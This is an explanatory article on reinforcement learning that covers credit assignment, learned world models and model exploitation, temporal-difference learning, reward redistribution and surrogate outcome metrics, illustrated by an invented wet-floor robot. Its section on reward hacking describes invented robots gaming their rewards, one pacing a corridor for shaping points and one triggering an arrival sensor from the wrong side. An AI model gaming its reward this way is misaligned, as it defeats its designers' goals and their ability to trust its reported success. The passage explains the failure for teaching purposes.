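# Learning the Long-Term Consequences of Actions: Simulation, Outcome Labels, In-the-Moment Rewards, and Their Transfer to Physical Robots

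## How can an agent judge an action whose outcome it cannot know?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and receiving a number that measures how well it did. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes it as the problem of an agent that has to learn behaviour by trial and error in a dynamic environment. The agent can be a Go program, a controller for network traffic or a walking robot. Unlike a classifier, which trains on examples labelled with the right answers, the agent never sees the correct action. It also produces its own training data, because its actions determine which situations it meets next.

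An action is good or bad largely because of what it leads to, but the agent has to choose before it finds out. Designers can help in three ways: they can give the agent a model that predicts consequences, wait for the outcome and label it, or score the action immediately, before anyone knows the outcome.

### States, rewards and returns

At each step the agent is in some *state*, which is everything about the current situation that affects what happens next, and it picks an *action*. The environment responds with a new state and a *reward*, a single number set by a rule called the *reward function*. The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it picks actions, usually a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs an action or a probability for each action. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, and a *rollout* is the sequence of states and actions along the way.

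A real robot can rarely observe the full state of its environment. For example, its camera can show a shiny floor but not the friction that determines whether the robot falls. Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that researchers often simplify by assuming that the agent's observation reveals the full state.

The agent's objective is the *return*, the sum of rewards over the episode, usually with a discount on later ones:

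Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts. A reward of 10 that is delayed by ten steps counts as about 3.5 at γ = 0.9 and about 9 at γ = 0.99. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives an example in which choosing the highest next reward can be a mistake. A drone that serves as a flying base station earns the most immediate reward by hovering over a dense cluster of users. If its battery is nearly empty, hovering may soon end the mission, so it is better to give up some reward and recharge.

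To act on the return before it arrives, the agent needs an estimate of it. The *value function* v(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows a given policy. The action value q(s, a) is the same expectation when the agent first takes action a and only then goes back to the policy. The difference between them,

A(s, a) = q(s, a) − v(s),

is the *advantage*: how much better this action is than what the policy does on average in the same state. Many algorithms work directly on the advantage. They raise the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lower it for the rest, in proportion to its size.

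By the Bellman equation, the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the state that follows. The agent can therefore correct its estimate of a state's value after a single step, without waiting for the episode to end, by comparing it with the reward it just got plus γ times its estimate for the new state. This correction relies on the agent's own estimate for the new state, which may be poor.

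Suppose a robot takes forty steps, falls on the last one and gets a reward of minus 20. Working out which step was at fault is the *credit assignment* problem. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trace it to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky and restate it as learning, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action influences an outcome. Feedback is late and noisy, so a lucky result can make a bad decision look good. The survey also describes a small problem in which the first move alone decides whether the agent reaches the goal. Every later move is optimal because none can change the result, so an agent can know a perfect course of action without knowing which move mattered.

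### Three sources of guidance

Murphy writes the agent's objective as an expected sum of rewards, with the expectation taken over the policy's choices and the environment's responses to them. The agent knows its own policy but usually does not know how the environment will respond. Each source of guidance is a way to deal with this uncertainty.

A *world model* is a learned model of the environment that predicts the next state and the reward from a given state and action. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the wider AI literature now uses the term for general-purpose simulators of many kinds, but this narrower sense is common in reinforcement learning. Roboticists also use a *physics simulator*, hand-written software that computes motion and contact from physical equations. With either one, the agent can test an action without taking it in the real environment. But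 the policy also learns from the model's errors, and may come to depend on those that increase its reward (*model exploitation*).

An agent also needs a way to judge the outcomes it predicts. A model can predict that the robot will be lying on the floor in two seconds, but somebody still has to decide that this outcome gets a reward of minus 20. World models in the narrow sense do predict reward, but they learn to do so from rewards that came from outside the model.

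An *outcome label* is a judgement of success or quality given from outside the agent after the result is known, so it requires no forecast. Examples are the final score of a game and the verdict of a person who watches a robot's attempt and marks it a success or a failure. Such rewards tend to be *sparse*, meaning the agent receives a number only at the end of an episode or at rare events. The learning algorithm then has to work out which actions led to it.

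An *in-the-moment reward* rates an action when the agent takes it. These rewards are typically *dense*, with a number at nearly every step, which makes it easier to work out which action mattered. Bista's reward for the drones, for example, adds points for good service and subtracts weighted penalties for energy use, collisions and violations of constraints. The weights reflect the designer's guesses about what matters. Weighting service too heavily makes the drones waste energy, while weighting energy too heavily gives users a poor connection. Researchers who train language models similarly distinguish process rewards, which rate the steps of an answer, from outcome rewards, which rate the final result.

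### A robot and a wet floor

An invented example makes the differences concrete. A robot has to get to the far side of a building. It can cross a wet floor, for 10 points on arrival and minus 20 for a fall, or take a dry detour that brings 6 points for certain. Let p be the probability of a fall, and leave discounting aside. Crossing then has an expected return of

10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p,

which beats the detour only if p is below 4/30, or about 0.13. On the real floor p is 0.30, so crossing is worth 1 point and the robot should go round.

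(Discounting would move the threshold. If the crossing takes 10 steps, with any fall counted at the end, and the detour takes 20, then γ = 0.98 raises the threshold to about 0.17, because the longer wait makes the 6 points worth less. A discount factor can look like a technicality, but here it makes the robot more willing to fall.)

Suppose the engineers build a simulator with too much grip, so that p is 0.02 instead of the true 0.3. The simulator values crossing at 9.4, so the robot crosses, and on average each real trip earns 5 points less than the detour would. The reward and the arithmetic are both correct, but the model is wrong. Such an error does harm only if it moves the estimate across the threshold where the robot's choice changes. A simulator with p at 0.15 also understates the risk, by half, but it values the crossing at 5.5 and still sends the robot on the detour. An advantage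 of using a simulator is that the robot can choose a route without a single real fall.

Outcome labels need no simulator. The robot crosses the real wet floor and scores 10 for a clean crossing or minus 20 for a fall. Over many attempts the average settles at 1, below the detour's 6, and the robot learns to take the detour. After only a few attempts, it may wrongly favor the wet floor. The chance of three clean crossings in a row is 0.7³, about 34 percent, and a robot with that record has no evidence against the wet floor. Even after ten crossings, one fall leaves an average of 7, still above the detour's 6, and the chance of at most one fall in ten is about 15 percent. The robot can also expect to fall three times during those ten crossings.

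Luck can also mislead in the other direction. On a floor where p really is 0.02, a robot that happens to fall on its first try may from then on avoid a crossing worth 9.4. Since it never goes back, it never collects the data that would correct its estimate. This is the usual tension between *exploration*, trying actions of uncertain value, and *exploitation*, taking the action that currently looks best. Pignatelli and colleagues also point out that action values in general record correlations between actions and returns, and become unreliable when the environment changes. If a cleaner dries the floor, the robot's low value for crossing is out of date. A robot that had learned that the water caused the falls could adjust at once, but causes are much harder to learn from experience.

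The advantage would be a good way to score the robot's first step onto the wet tiles, before it has either fallen or arrived. If the current policy takes each route half the time, the true value of the fork is 3.5, so stepping onto the wet floor has an advantage of −2.5 and turning towards the detour has an advantage of +2.5. With the simulator's figures, the value of the fork is 7.7 and crossing has an advantage of +1.7, so the score would favour crossing over the detour.

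The evaluator scores the step without doing this calculation. A cautious evaluator gives the wet step a low score, and the robot takes the detour without ever having fallen. The detour is the right choice at p = 0.30, but at p = 0.02 it loses 3.4 points per trip. An evaluator who rewards speed towards the far door sends the robot across the water regardless of p. An in-the-moment score always includes an estimate of the consequences, even if it is unwritten. Scoring this way is therefore fast and takes little effort when the evaluator knows floors, but the score is hard to check when the evaluator does not.

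### An action or its result, the world or a simulation

Judging an action involves two separate choices. One is whether to score the action or the result it led to, and the other is whether that result comes from the world or from a simulation of it. People often blur these choices by presenting simulation and outcome labels as rivals, but either option in the first can be combined with either option in the second.

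| | Results from the real floor | Results from a simulator |
|---|---|---|
| **The result gets the score** | The robot crosses and receives 10 or −20 | A simulated robot crosses and receives 10 or −20 |
| **The action gets the score** | An evaluator who has watched real crossings rates the first wet step | An evaluator who has watched only simulated crossings rates the same step |

Moving from the left column to the right saves the robot some falls but adds the simulator's errors. The robot gets an earlier signal in the bottom row than in the top, but that signal includes the evaluator's errors. An evaluator who has watched no crossings of either kind can only guess at a score.

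The learning problem looks much the same wherever the experience comes from. Pignatelli and colleagues define credit assignment over a body of experience, which can come from recorded demonstrations, live interaction or a model inside the agent. The algorithm cannot distinguish a simulated fall from a real one by the numbers alone, so the engineers have to know how far to trust the simulator.

Working systems use these methods together. Bista recounts that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, combined policy and value networks with self-play and tree search. The rules of Go determine exactly how each move changes the board, so they give the search a perfect simulator. The result of the game is an outcome label, and the value network rates positions long before the game ends. Zidan and colleagues explain that DeepMind's later MuZero is not given the rules and learns a model that predicts only the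 quantities required for planning.

The value function connects the sources by learning from real or simulated outcomes and then providing a score for the present moment. When it is accurate, the action with the highest estimated value also has the best expected outcome, whichever source the estimate came from. When one source is wrong, the sources can lead the agent to different actions.

Robotics needs the mixture because, as Bista observes, a drone cannot crash thousands of times in the real world while it learns. Robots therefore learn from simulated results, often with a reward at each step, and engineers judge them by what they do on hardware.

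### Reward hacking and the sim-to-real gap

*Reward hacking* means earning high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. Bista also calls it specification gaming and describes behaviour that is mathematically optimal but wrong in practice. Suppose the designer of the wet-floor robot adds a point for every metre it moves towards the far door, to speed up learning (*reward shaping*), but forgets to subtract points for moving away. The robot can then collect points for the whole episode by pacing back and forth in the dry corridor. Reward hacking is still possible when only the result is scored. If a sensor on the far door registers arrival, a robot with a long enough arm can trigger it from the near side. None of this requires intent, because training strengthens any behaviour that earns reward.

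The robot crosses the water because the simulator has the wrong probability of falling, not because the robot is hacking its reward. The reward function matches the designer's goal, which is for the robot to arrive without falling. The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and on the physical robot. For the crossing policy, it is 9.4 − 1 = 8.4 points. The size of the gap depends on the policy as well as the simulator. A policy that always takes the detour earns 6 points in both the faulty simulator and the building, because it never crosses the part of the floor that the engineers modeled incorrectly.

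## How does an agent learn to predict consequences, and how far can it trust the predictions?

The simulator in the wet-floor example was wrong because its engineers misjudged the grip. A robot could instead walk on the floor, record what happens and fit a model to the recordings, an approach called *model-based reinforcement learning*. Engineers then don't have to write down the physics, but the model will still have errors, typically the worst ones where the robot has little data.

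Most systems of this kind run a loop:

1. The agent acts in the real environment and stores every transition: the state, the action, the reward and the next state.
2. It trains a model, usually a neural network, to predict the reward and the next state from the state and the action.
3. It generates imagined rollouts. From a recorded state the policy picks an action, the model predicts what follows, the policy picks another action in the predicted state, and so on.
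4. It uses the imagined rollouts to improve the policy or to choose a plan.
5. It goes back to the real environment with the new policy and collects more transitions.

Step 2 is easier than reinforcement learning as a whole because the recording contains the right answer. The robot's log includes where the robot ended up after acting on the wet floor, but not which action would have been best. The model can also learn from transitions that earned no reward.

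*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Dyna, an architecture Richard Sutton published in 1990. A Dyna agent alternates between learning from real and imagined transitions. Imagined transitions require only computation, so fifty real crossings can supply the starting points for thousands of imagined ones. The imagined crossings help the agent work out what the real ones imply for its decisions, but they contain no new information about the floor.

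### Planning at decision time and training in imagination

An agent can use its model when it chooses an action. It predicts the results of several candidate plans, carries out the first action of the best one, and plans again from wherever it ends up. This is *planning at decision time*, and MuZero's tree search is an example. Deep Visual Foresight was an early version for robots. It predicted the future pixels of a camera image for each candidate plan (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*).

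With *training in imagination*, the policy practises on imagined rollouts beforehand. When it's time to act, it outputs an action without running the model, so the robot can react quickly. But if the model is corrected or the goal changes, the policy needs more training, while a planner can use the new model or goal immediately.

The computation needed for planning grows quickly. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) reimplements WebDreamer, a planner for agents that operate a computer. At each step, the planner considers three candidate actions and simulates each one three times, so it chooses one action from nine simulations, each several steps long, which a value function scores. The benefit is small once the agents have tutorials, perhaps because a tutorial already explains what the clicks lead to. The scoring can also go wrong independently of the predictions.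 In about 10 to 16 percent of samples, the scoring model reached the original cap on output length before giving a verdict, and those futures scored zero.

*World Action Planner* (2026) had a more encouraging result. It adapted a world model to a real robot's surroundings using ten recorded attempts, all of them failures. The model could then simulate successful placements of a can, though its training had included none. A policy that learns by copying would have had no successful attempts to copy, but a world model can learn from failures because they still show how the arm and the can move.

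### From Dyna to Dreamer

Dyna does not specify what the model should predict when the agent receives camera images. SimPLe (2020) predicted whole frames of Atari games. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists SimPLe among the first model-based methods for high-dimensional images. Predicting every pixel is slow, and most pixels are irrelevant to the agent's decision.

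PlaNet and then Dreamer, both by Danijar Hafner and collaborators, moved the predictions into a *latent state*, a compact set of numbers that a network computes from the image. PlaNet planned with these predictions at decision time, while Dreamer trained a policy on them. *DiffDreamer* (2026), which applies the approach to quadrotor drones, describes the DreamerV3 version. In that version, the latent state has a deterministic part that carries information forward from earlier steps and a random part for what the model can't predict with certainty. The model uses both parts to predict the reward and whether the episode continues, and to reconstruct the image. The policy and the value function train entirely on imagined sequences of latent states.

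These sequences have to stop somewhere, usually long before the task does, so the agent needs an estimate of everything that comes after. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the target that Dreamer uses:

Vₜ^λ = r̂ₜ + γ[(1 − λ) v(zₜ₊₁) + λ Vₜ₊₁^λ]

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, z the latent state and v the learned value function. With λ = 0, the target is one predicted reward plus the discounted value of the next state. With λ = 1, the target is the sum of all the predicted rewards in the rollout, with the value function used only at the end. The textbook's sample code sets λ to 0.95. A lower λ reduces the effect of errors late in the rollout but makes the agent depend more on the value function, which can also be wrong.

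DreamerV3 became known for collecting diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task that takes experienced players about 20 minutes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that it was the first algorithm to do so from scratch, without human recordings or an adaptive curriculum. All the paper's Minecraft agents found diamonds within 100 million steps, which is a lot of practice for a physical robot, since it can break.

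Its successor, Dreamer 4, skips the last step of the loop above, the return to the environment, so it never practices in the real game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, gave it 2,541 hours of recorded human play. It first learned to predict the video, then to predict the players' actions and the rewards for 20 tasks. It then improved its policy by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts.

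The researchers then tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 hour-long episodes in random worlds. It made an iron pickaxe in 29 percent of them and found a diamond in 0.7 percent, or about seven episodes. An agent built on Gemma 3, a pretrained vision-language model, learned only by imitating the same recordings and made the pickaxe in 11 percent. Comparing Dreamer 4 with its own version from before the imagined practice is more informative, because only the practice differs. After the practice, success rates were higher and the agent reached its milestones sooner.

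Dreamer 4 learned in imagination how to do each task, but people set the order of the tasks. The agent acts 20 times a second and discounts future rewards by γ = 0.997 per step, so a reward one minute away counts for about 3 percent of its size. That horizon is too short to plan 20 minutes of play, or some 24,000 actions, so the researchers used a fixed sequence of prompts to lead the agent from one task to the next.

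A human also played inside Dreamer 4's model to test whether it responds properly to actions. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall, compared with 5 in the best earlier model tested. That earlier model tended to generate large structures after the player had placed a few blocks. Dreamer 4's model stays consistent over only 9.6 seconds of context, and inventory items sometimes change by themselves.

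Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) introduces Dreamer-CDP, which predicts abstract states instead of reconstructing images, so it is less likely to use capacity on prominent but irrelevant visual detail. *Dream to Remember* (2026) uses the older DreamerV2 to generate simulated experience, on which a robot policy learns new tasks and rehearses old ones. The same work also suggests that the accuracy a model needs depends on its use. A second model didn't reliably generate complete, successful attempts at unfamiliar tasks, but it was good enough for rehearsal, where the policy only has to retain what it already knows.

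### How errors grow

If a model predicts the next state correctly 99 percent of the time, its imagined rollout has about a 90 percent chance of still matching reality after 10 steps and a 37 percent chance after 100. After an error, the model makes its next prediction from a state the agent isn't in, and possibly from one that could never occur. Zidan and colleagues list this problem, called *compounding error*, among the field's persistent challenges.

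For continuous quantities such as position, the growth of prediction error depends largely on whether the system shrinks or enlarges existing deviations. Suppose the model adds an error of 1 millimetre at each step. If the system shrinks existing deviations by a tenth per step, as a well-damped arm might, the total error never exceeds 10 millimetres. If it enlarges them by a tenth per step, as a robot that is tipping over might, the total reaches 16 millimetres after 10 steps and more than a metre after 50.

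The *simulation lemma*, which Timor and colleagues trace to a 2002 paper by Kearns and Singh, limits how far such errors can distort a policy's value. Assume that rewards lie between 0 and Rmax and that the model's distribution over next states is off by at most d in total variation, for every state and action. (Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.) Then, for any policy,

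|value in the world − value in the model| ≤ γ · d · Rmax / (1 − γ)².

The square comes from two separate effects. The value of whatever follows a step lies between 0 and Rmax / (1 − γ), so one wrong prediction can shift the expected future by at most d times that amount. The agent relies on such a prediction at every step, and the steps, discounted, add up to another factor of 1 / (1 − γ). (Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, print the bound without the leading γ, which makes it slightly looser. The one-step decomposition in their proofs supplies the γ.)

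If d = 0.01 and Rmax = 1, then at γ = 0.9 the highest possible value is 10 and the bound is 0.9, which is a useful guarantee. Raising γ to 0.99 makes the agent look ten times as far ahead. The highest possible value rises to 100 and the bound rises to 99, which guarantees almost nothing, even though the model is just as accurate.

This is a worst case, and whether anything like it happens depends on what the model gets wrong. Suppose a robot earns one point for every step it stays upright, falls with a probability of 1 percent per step, and trains on a model that contains no falls. With γ = 0.99, the value of walking is 100 under the model. The true value is about 99 if the robot gets up immediately after a fall and loses only one point, but about 50 if it can't get up. The lemma gives the same bound for both errors because d = 0.01 in each case.

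Timor and colleagues tested how loose such bounds are in practice. Their version measures the model's error as the distance between predicted and actual states, and accounts for how strongly the system and the policy amplify small differences. The bound held in all 525 test cases. In the median case it was about 29 times the actual error on one benchmark and 286 times on the other, but in the most extreme cases the actual error came within about 0.1 percent of the bound. The bound is therefore typically far too pessimistic, but dividing it by 29 would not give a reliable one. The proof also requires the discounted amplification to stay below one per step, so it doesn't apply to the tipping robot.

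Their version includes a separate term for errors in the learned reward, which grows only with 1 / (1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, a reward that is off by 0.01 at every step shifts the value by at most 1 point. Unlike systematic errors, random errors in the reward average out over many rollouts, so they matter even less, although they slow learning.

### Why an accurate model can still mislead

The lemma's d is the error in the worst state, but engineers usually measure a model by its average error on recorded data. Suppose 1 percent of the trips in the robot's log cross the wet floor, and the model puts the chance of a fall there at 0.02 when it is really 0.30. Averaged over the log, this error is less than 0.3 percentage points. But crossing scores better than the detour in the model, so a policy trained on it crosses every time. The model's error on the trips the robot now makes is 28 percentage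 points.

Model exploitation arises this way because training steers the policy towards whatever the model overrates. Dann and colleagues measure this risk with a coverage constant κ, the largest factor by which any policy of interest visits a situation more often than the recorded data does. In the example, κ is at least 100. Their guarantees multiply the average error on the data by κ, so if the data leaves out a situation that the policy visits, κ is infinite and there is no guarantee.

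A planner can exploit a model's errors even if the model isn't biased towards optimism, because choosing the plan with the highest estimate favors plans the model has overestimated. Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that are all worth exactly 0, and the model's estimates err at random with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest estimate will be about 2.5 points on average, or about 3.2 with 1,000 plans. A more thorough search is more likely to find a good plan, if there is one, but also more likely to find a large error.

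More accurate predictions don't always help either, because the added accuracy may be about things that don't affect how good a policy is. Dann and colleagues give the example of a room with a television showing static. A model that ignores the screen predicts the video badly but can still give every policy its correct value. A model that uses some of its limited capacity to fit the static may get worse at predicting what affects those values.

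### How to limit the damage

One remedy, used in model-based policy optimization (MBPO, published in 2019), is to keep imagined rollouts short and start each one from a real, recorded state. If each step has a 1 percent chance of going wrong, a five-step rollout has a 95 percent chance of containing no errors. The agent can still learn about distant consequences because the value function passes information back from one short rollout to another, but the agent relies on the value function for everything beyond the fifth step.

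Another is to train several models on the same data from different random starting points. The predictions of such an *ensemble* tend to differ more where data is scarce, so the agent can subtract a penalty for disagreement from the predicted reward. If five models put the chance of a fall at 0.02, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.21, the average is 0.08 and crossing looks worth 7.6 points, more than the detour's 6. But the five models' values for crossing have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. Subtracting that as the penalty lowers the value of crossing to 5.5, so the robot takes the detour.

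If the chance of a fall really is 0.08, the penalty makes the robot too cautious, and it loses 1.6 points per trip. The penalty also doesn't protect against a mistake that all five models share, which is quite possible when they have learned from the same recordings.

Fresh data from the current policy addresses the problem more directly. A policy that exploits an error in the model leads the robot into situations where the model is wrong, and the real outcomes reveal the error. The robot crosses the wet floor and falls a few times, and the next version of the model predicts the danger more accurately. DayDreamer, which Wang and colleagues cite, applied Dreamer's imagined practice to physical robots. But this remedy requires real falls, and it rarely corrects a model that overestimates the danger, because the policy then avoids the wet floor, like the robot that happened to fall on its first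 try.

Dreamer 4 can't collect fresh data, so Hafner and colleagues instead use a penalty during imagined practice to keep the policy close to a frozen copy of itself that had learned from human play. The policy learns from selected recordings in which players accomplish a task. But the part of the model that predicts what happens next learns only from an unselected sample, because a model that had seen mostly successes might predict success whatever the agent did.

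Dann and colleagues go further and train the simulator against the policies that would exploit it. They set up a game in which one player searches for the policy whose value in the simulator differs most from its value in the world, and the other adjusts the simulator to make that largest difference small:

min over simulators of [max over policies of |value in the world − value in the simulator|].

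Searching through all policies is impractical, so they turn the search into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. An agent acts in the real environment and earns reward wherever the simulator's prediction of the next state is wrong. They prove that the simulator's error about any policy's value is at most a constant times the highest return such an agent can earn. The constant depends on how sharply values change between neighbouring states. In practice, a critic network estimates where the predictions are wrong, a data-collecting policy goes there, and the simulator trains on the data it collects. Because errors of either sign earn reward, the policy can also earn reward by testing the floor that the simulator wrongly predicts is dangerous.

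In the first comparison, on five simulated control problems, the method reduced prediction error in the sensitive regions, such as contact with the ground, by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. On the pendulum, its error was lower than the baseline's in the sensitive region (0.081 against 0.178) but higher on average (0.076 against 0.055), which is the tradeoff the method is supposed to make. The comparison favors the new method, though, because the baseline learned only from data that underrepresented the sensitive regions, while the new method could collect more.

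The second comparison is fairer. Both methods got a million steps in the environment, which the baseline used to pursue reward as usual. The researchers then trained a new policy entirely inside each finished simulator and tested it outside. Policies trained with the new method's simulator came close to the best possible return on all four tasks, while those trained with the baseline's failed on three. Since the baseline had also collected fresh data from its own policy, these results suggest that it matters a good deal whether the agent looks for the model's errors or just runs into them. However, the environment outside the learned simulator was MuJoCo, itself a physics simulator, and the tasks were small ones such as balancing a pole on a cart. Looking for the model's errors on a physical robot could require making it fall deliberately.

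## What can an agent learn from outcomes that are labelled afterwards?

A robot that learns only from outcome labels needs no model of the floor, so this is called *model-free* learning. The robot can't exploit errors in a model it doesn't have, but it has to make real trips to get its labels, and each label covers a whole trip rather than a single step.

### Monte Carlo and temporal-difference learning

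A *Monte Carlo* method waits until the episode is over. It then moves its estimate for every state the agent visited part of the way towards the return that actually followed:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[G − V(s)]

The step size α sets how far the estimate moves. *Temporal-difference* (TD) learning, which Bista traces to a 1988 paper by Richard Sutton, instead makes the one-step correction that follows from the Bellman equation:

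V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Suppose the wet floor has a first tile and a halfway point, and the robot only ever falls after halfway. The current estimates are 4 points for the first tile and 5 for halfway, α is 0.1, and there is no discounting. The robot reaches halfway, then falls and gets −20. Monte Carlo lowers the first tile to 4 + 0.1(−20 − 4) = 1.6 and halfway to 2.5. TD raises the first tile to 4 + 0.1(0 + 5 − 4) = 4.1 when the robot reaches halfway, and lowers halfway to 2.5 after the fall. TD's estimate for the first tile is therefore slightly higher after a trip that ended in a fall, and drops only on the next trip, when TD uses the new estimate for halfway and lowers the first tile to 3.94.

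With a true fall rate of 0.30, the true value of both positions is 1. The Monte Carlo target is either 10 or −20, which is correct on average (unbiased) but has a standard deviation of about 14. TD's target for the first tile on that first trip is 5 whatever happens later, so it has no variance, but it is 4 too high. This bias shrinks as the estimate for halfway improves, whereas the noise in Monte Carlo targets remains and the agent has to average it out over many trips.

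Long delays make both problems worse. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove that the number of updates TD needs to correct its bias grows exponentially with the number of steps before the reward. With Monte Carlo, the number of estimates that pick up noise from a late reward can also grow exponentially. Many algorithms compromise by counting several real rewards and using an estimate for the rest. The λ in Dreamer's target sets this compromise for imagined rewards.

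### The price of waiting

Crossing beats the detour only if the fall rate is below about 0.13. A robot with a real fall rate of 0.30 needs roughly 30 crossings to find out that its rate is too high. After n crossings, the observed rate has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / n), and the gap between 0.30 and the break-even rate equals two standard errors at about n = 30. With average luck, the robot falls 9 times in those 30 crossings and earns about 150 points less than it would have on the detour. About 43 percent of robots on the same floor would fall eight times or fewer in 30 crossings, and would still be short of two standard errors.

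The number of crossings needed to distinguish a fall rate from the break-even rate grows with the inverse square of the gap between them. At a fall rate of 0.15, this takes about 1,800 crossings and 275 falls. However, a robot that never learns the difference loses only half a point per trip, so learning it may not be worthwhile.

Rare disasters are an exception, because outcome labels are a poor way to learn about them. If the robot lost 5,000 points for a fall instead of 20, the break-even rate would be about one fall in 1,250 crossings. On a floor where it falls on average once in 1,000 crossings, the robot should always take the detour, but it has a 37 percent chance of crossing 1,000 times without falling.

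### One label for a hundred actions

When an episode of 100 actions ends with one label, "success", from a person or a success detector on the robot, Monte Carlo learning gives every action the same credit. This works eventually, because irrelevant actions appear about as often in failures as in successes and their credit averages out. But a yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, and identifying one action out of 100 takes 6.6 bits. Even a perfect learner would need at least seven episodes to be sure of finding the action, and real algorithms need far more.

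An outcome label can also hide correct steps when a single step is wrong. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) studies language models that find paths through a network. In its outcome-reward setting, the model gets a reward of 1 only if every link in its path exists. A path with one invented link gets 0, the same as a path made entirely of invented links, whereas a step-level score would penalize only the links that don't exist.

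RUDDER redistributes a late reward to earlier steps. Arjona-Medina and colleagues train an LSTM, a neural network with a memory, on finished episodes to predict the final return at every step. The new reward for each action is the change in that prediction. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for fetching a parcel from a locked room. The network predicts a return of 0.4 until the robot picks up the key and 0.9 from then on. The first step gets 0.4, picking up the key gets 0.5, and a correction of 0.1 at the end brings the total to 1.

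Redistributing the reward leaves each episode's total unchanged, so the best policy stays the same. A hand-written bonus can change the best policy, as it did for the robot that paced the corridor for points. If the redistribution is perfect, the expected future reward is always zero, so the agent can compare actions by their average immediate reward.

The researchers tested this on a task in which only the first action affects the expected reward. The reward arrives at the end, after random events have added noise to it. The table gives the average number of episodes, over 100 trials, before the agent reliably chose the right first action. Q-learning is a TD method that learns action values.

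| Delay in steps | 10 | 20 | 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUDDER | 3,520 | 3,814 | 3,850 |
| Monte Carlo | 10,921 | 22,911 | 50,464 |
| Q-learning | 66,141 | 171,572 | 383,422 |

RUDDER's learning time hardly changes with the delay, but the researchers designed the task to expose the weaknesses of the other methods. Across 52 Atari games, adding RUDDER to PPO, a standard policy-learning algorithm, raised final scores in 29 and lowered them in 23, with the clearest gains where rewards came late. The researchers also warn that the LSTM takes extra time to train, works less well on very long episodes and can produce spurious rewards.

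Later methods divide the return in other ways. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that gives every step an equal share. An action that often appears in high-return episodes still receives a higher average share.

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, start from the outcome and work backwards. They compare the probability that the agent took an action, given what happened later, with the policy's ordinary probability of taking it:

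h(a | s, later state) / π(a | s)

If the action had no effect on reaching the later state, the ratio is 1. The advantage of an action is the average of (ratio − 1) times each later reward, plus a term for the immediate reward.

Suppose a robot chooses the wet floor or the detour with equal probability. If it falls, it must have chosen the wet floor, so the ratio is 1/0.5 = 2 for crossing and 0 for the detour. One fall therefore contributes −20 to crossing's advantage and +20 to the detour's, even though the robot didn't take the detour. Averaged over all outcomes, crossing's advantage is 0.15 × (−20) + 0.35 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = −2.5, the same as before. If the robot also flashes a lamp on half its trips, the ratio for flashing is 1 after a fall, so the fall doesn't count against flashing the lamp.

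The agent has to learn these probabilities, which is an ordinary prediction problem because its log records which action it took. In small tests by Harutyunyan and colleagues, this version handled noise in the intermediate rewards best. A second version, which uses the total return instead of a later state, did about as badly as the baseline in that test because it had to model the noise. But unlike the first version, it kept working when the agent couldn't tell which state it had reached. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists learning the probabilities from limited data as an open question.

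### When the outcome takes months

A company that changes its website may want to know whether customers will still be subscribing in 18 months, but it can't wait that long before every decision. Redistributing the reward doesn't help, because there is no reward yet. In 2019, Susan Athey and colleagues proposed the *surrogate index*, a prediction of the long-term outcome from short-term measurements. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which covers how companies handle this problem, calls each of these measurements a proxy metric.

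An analyst fits a model to old records that contain both the short-term measurements and the eventual outcome. In a new experiment, the analyst takes only the short-term measurements and uses the model to predict the long-term outcomes. The difference in predicted outcomes between the treated and untreated groups is the estimated long-term effect.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions that make this estimate valid. First, no unmeasured factor may influence both who gets the treatment and their outcomes, which random assignment ensures. Second, the relation between proxies and outcome must be the same in the old records and the new experiment. The third assumption, *surrogacy*, is the hardest to meet. It requires that once the analyst knows the proxies and the customers' prior characteristics, knowing who got the treatment does not help predict the outcome.

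Clickbait shows how this can fail. In an invented set of old records, loyal readers click 10 times a week and 90 percent of them stay, while casual readers click 4 times and 50 percent stay. A line fitted to these figures rises 6.7 percentage points in retention for each weekly click. If sensational headlines bring everyone two more clicks a week, the index predicts a gain of 13 points. But loyalty caused both the clicking and the staying, and the headlines don't make anyone loyal. They may even drive readers away, so that the proxy rises while the outcome falls. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) discusses this reversal, usually called the *surrogate paradox*.

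Kallus and Mao (2020), in *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects*, write that the strong surrogate conditions "almost always fail in practice". They estimate from a limited number of real long-term outcomes and use proxies to make those estimates more precise, so the proxies don't have to replace the outcomes entirely.

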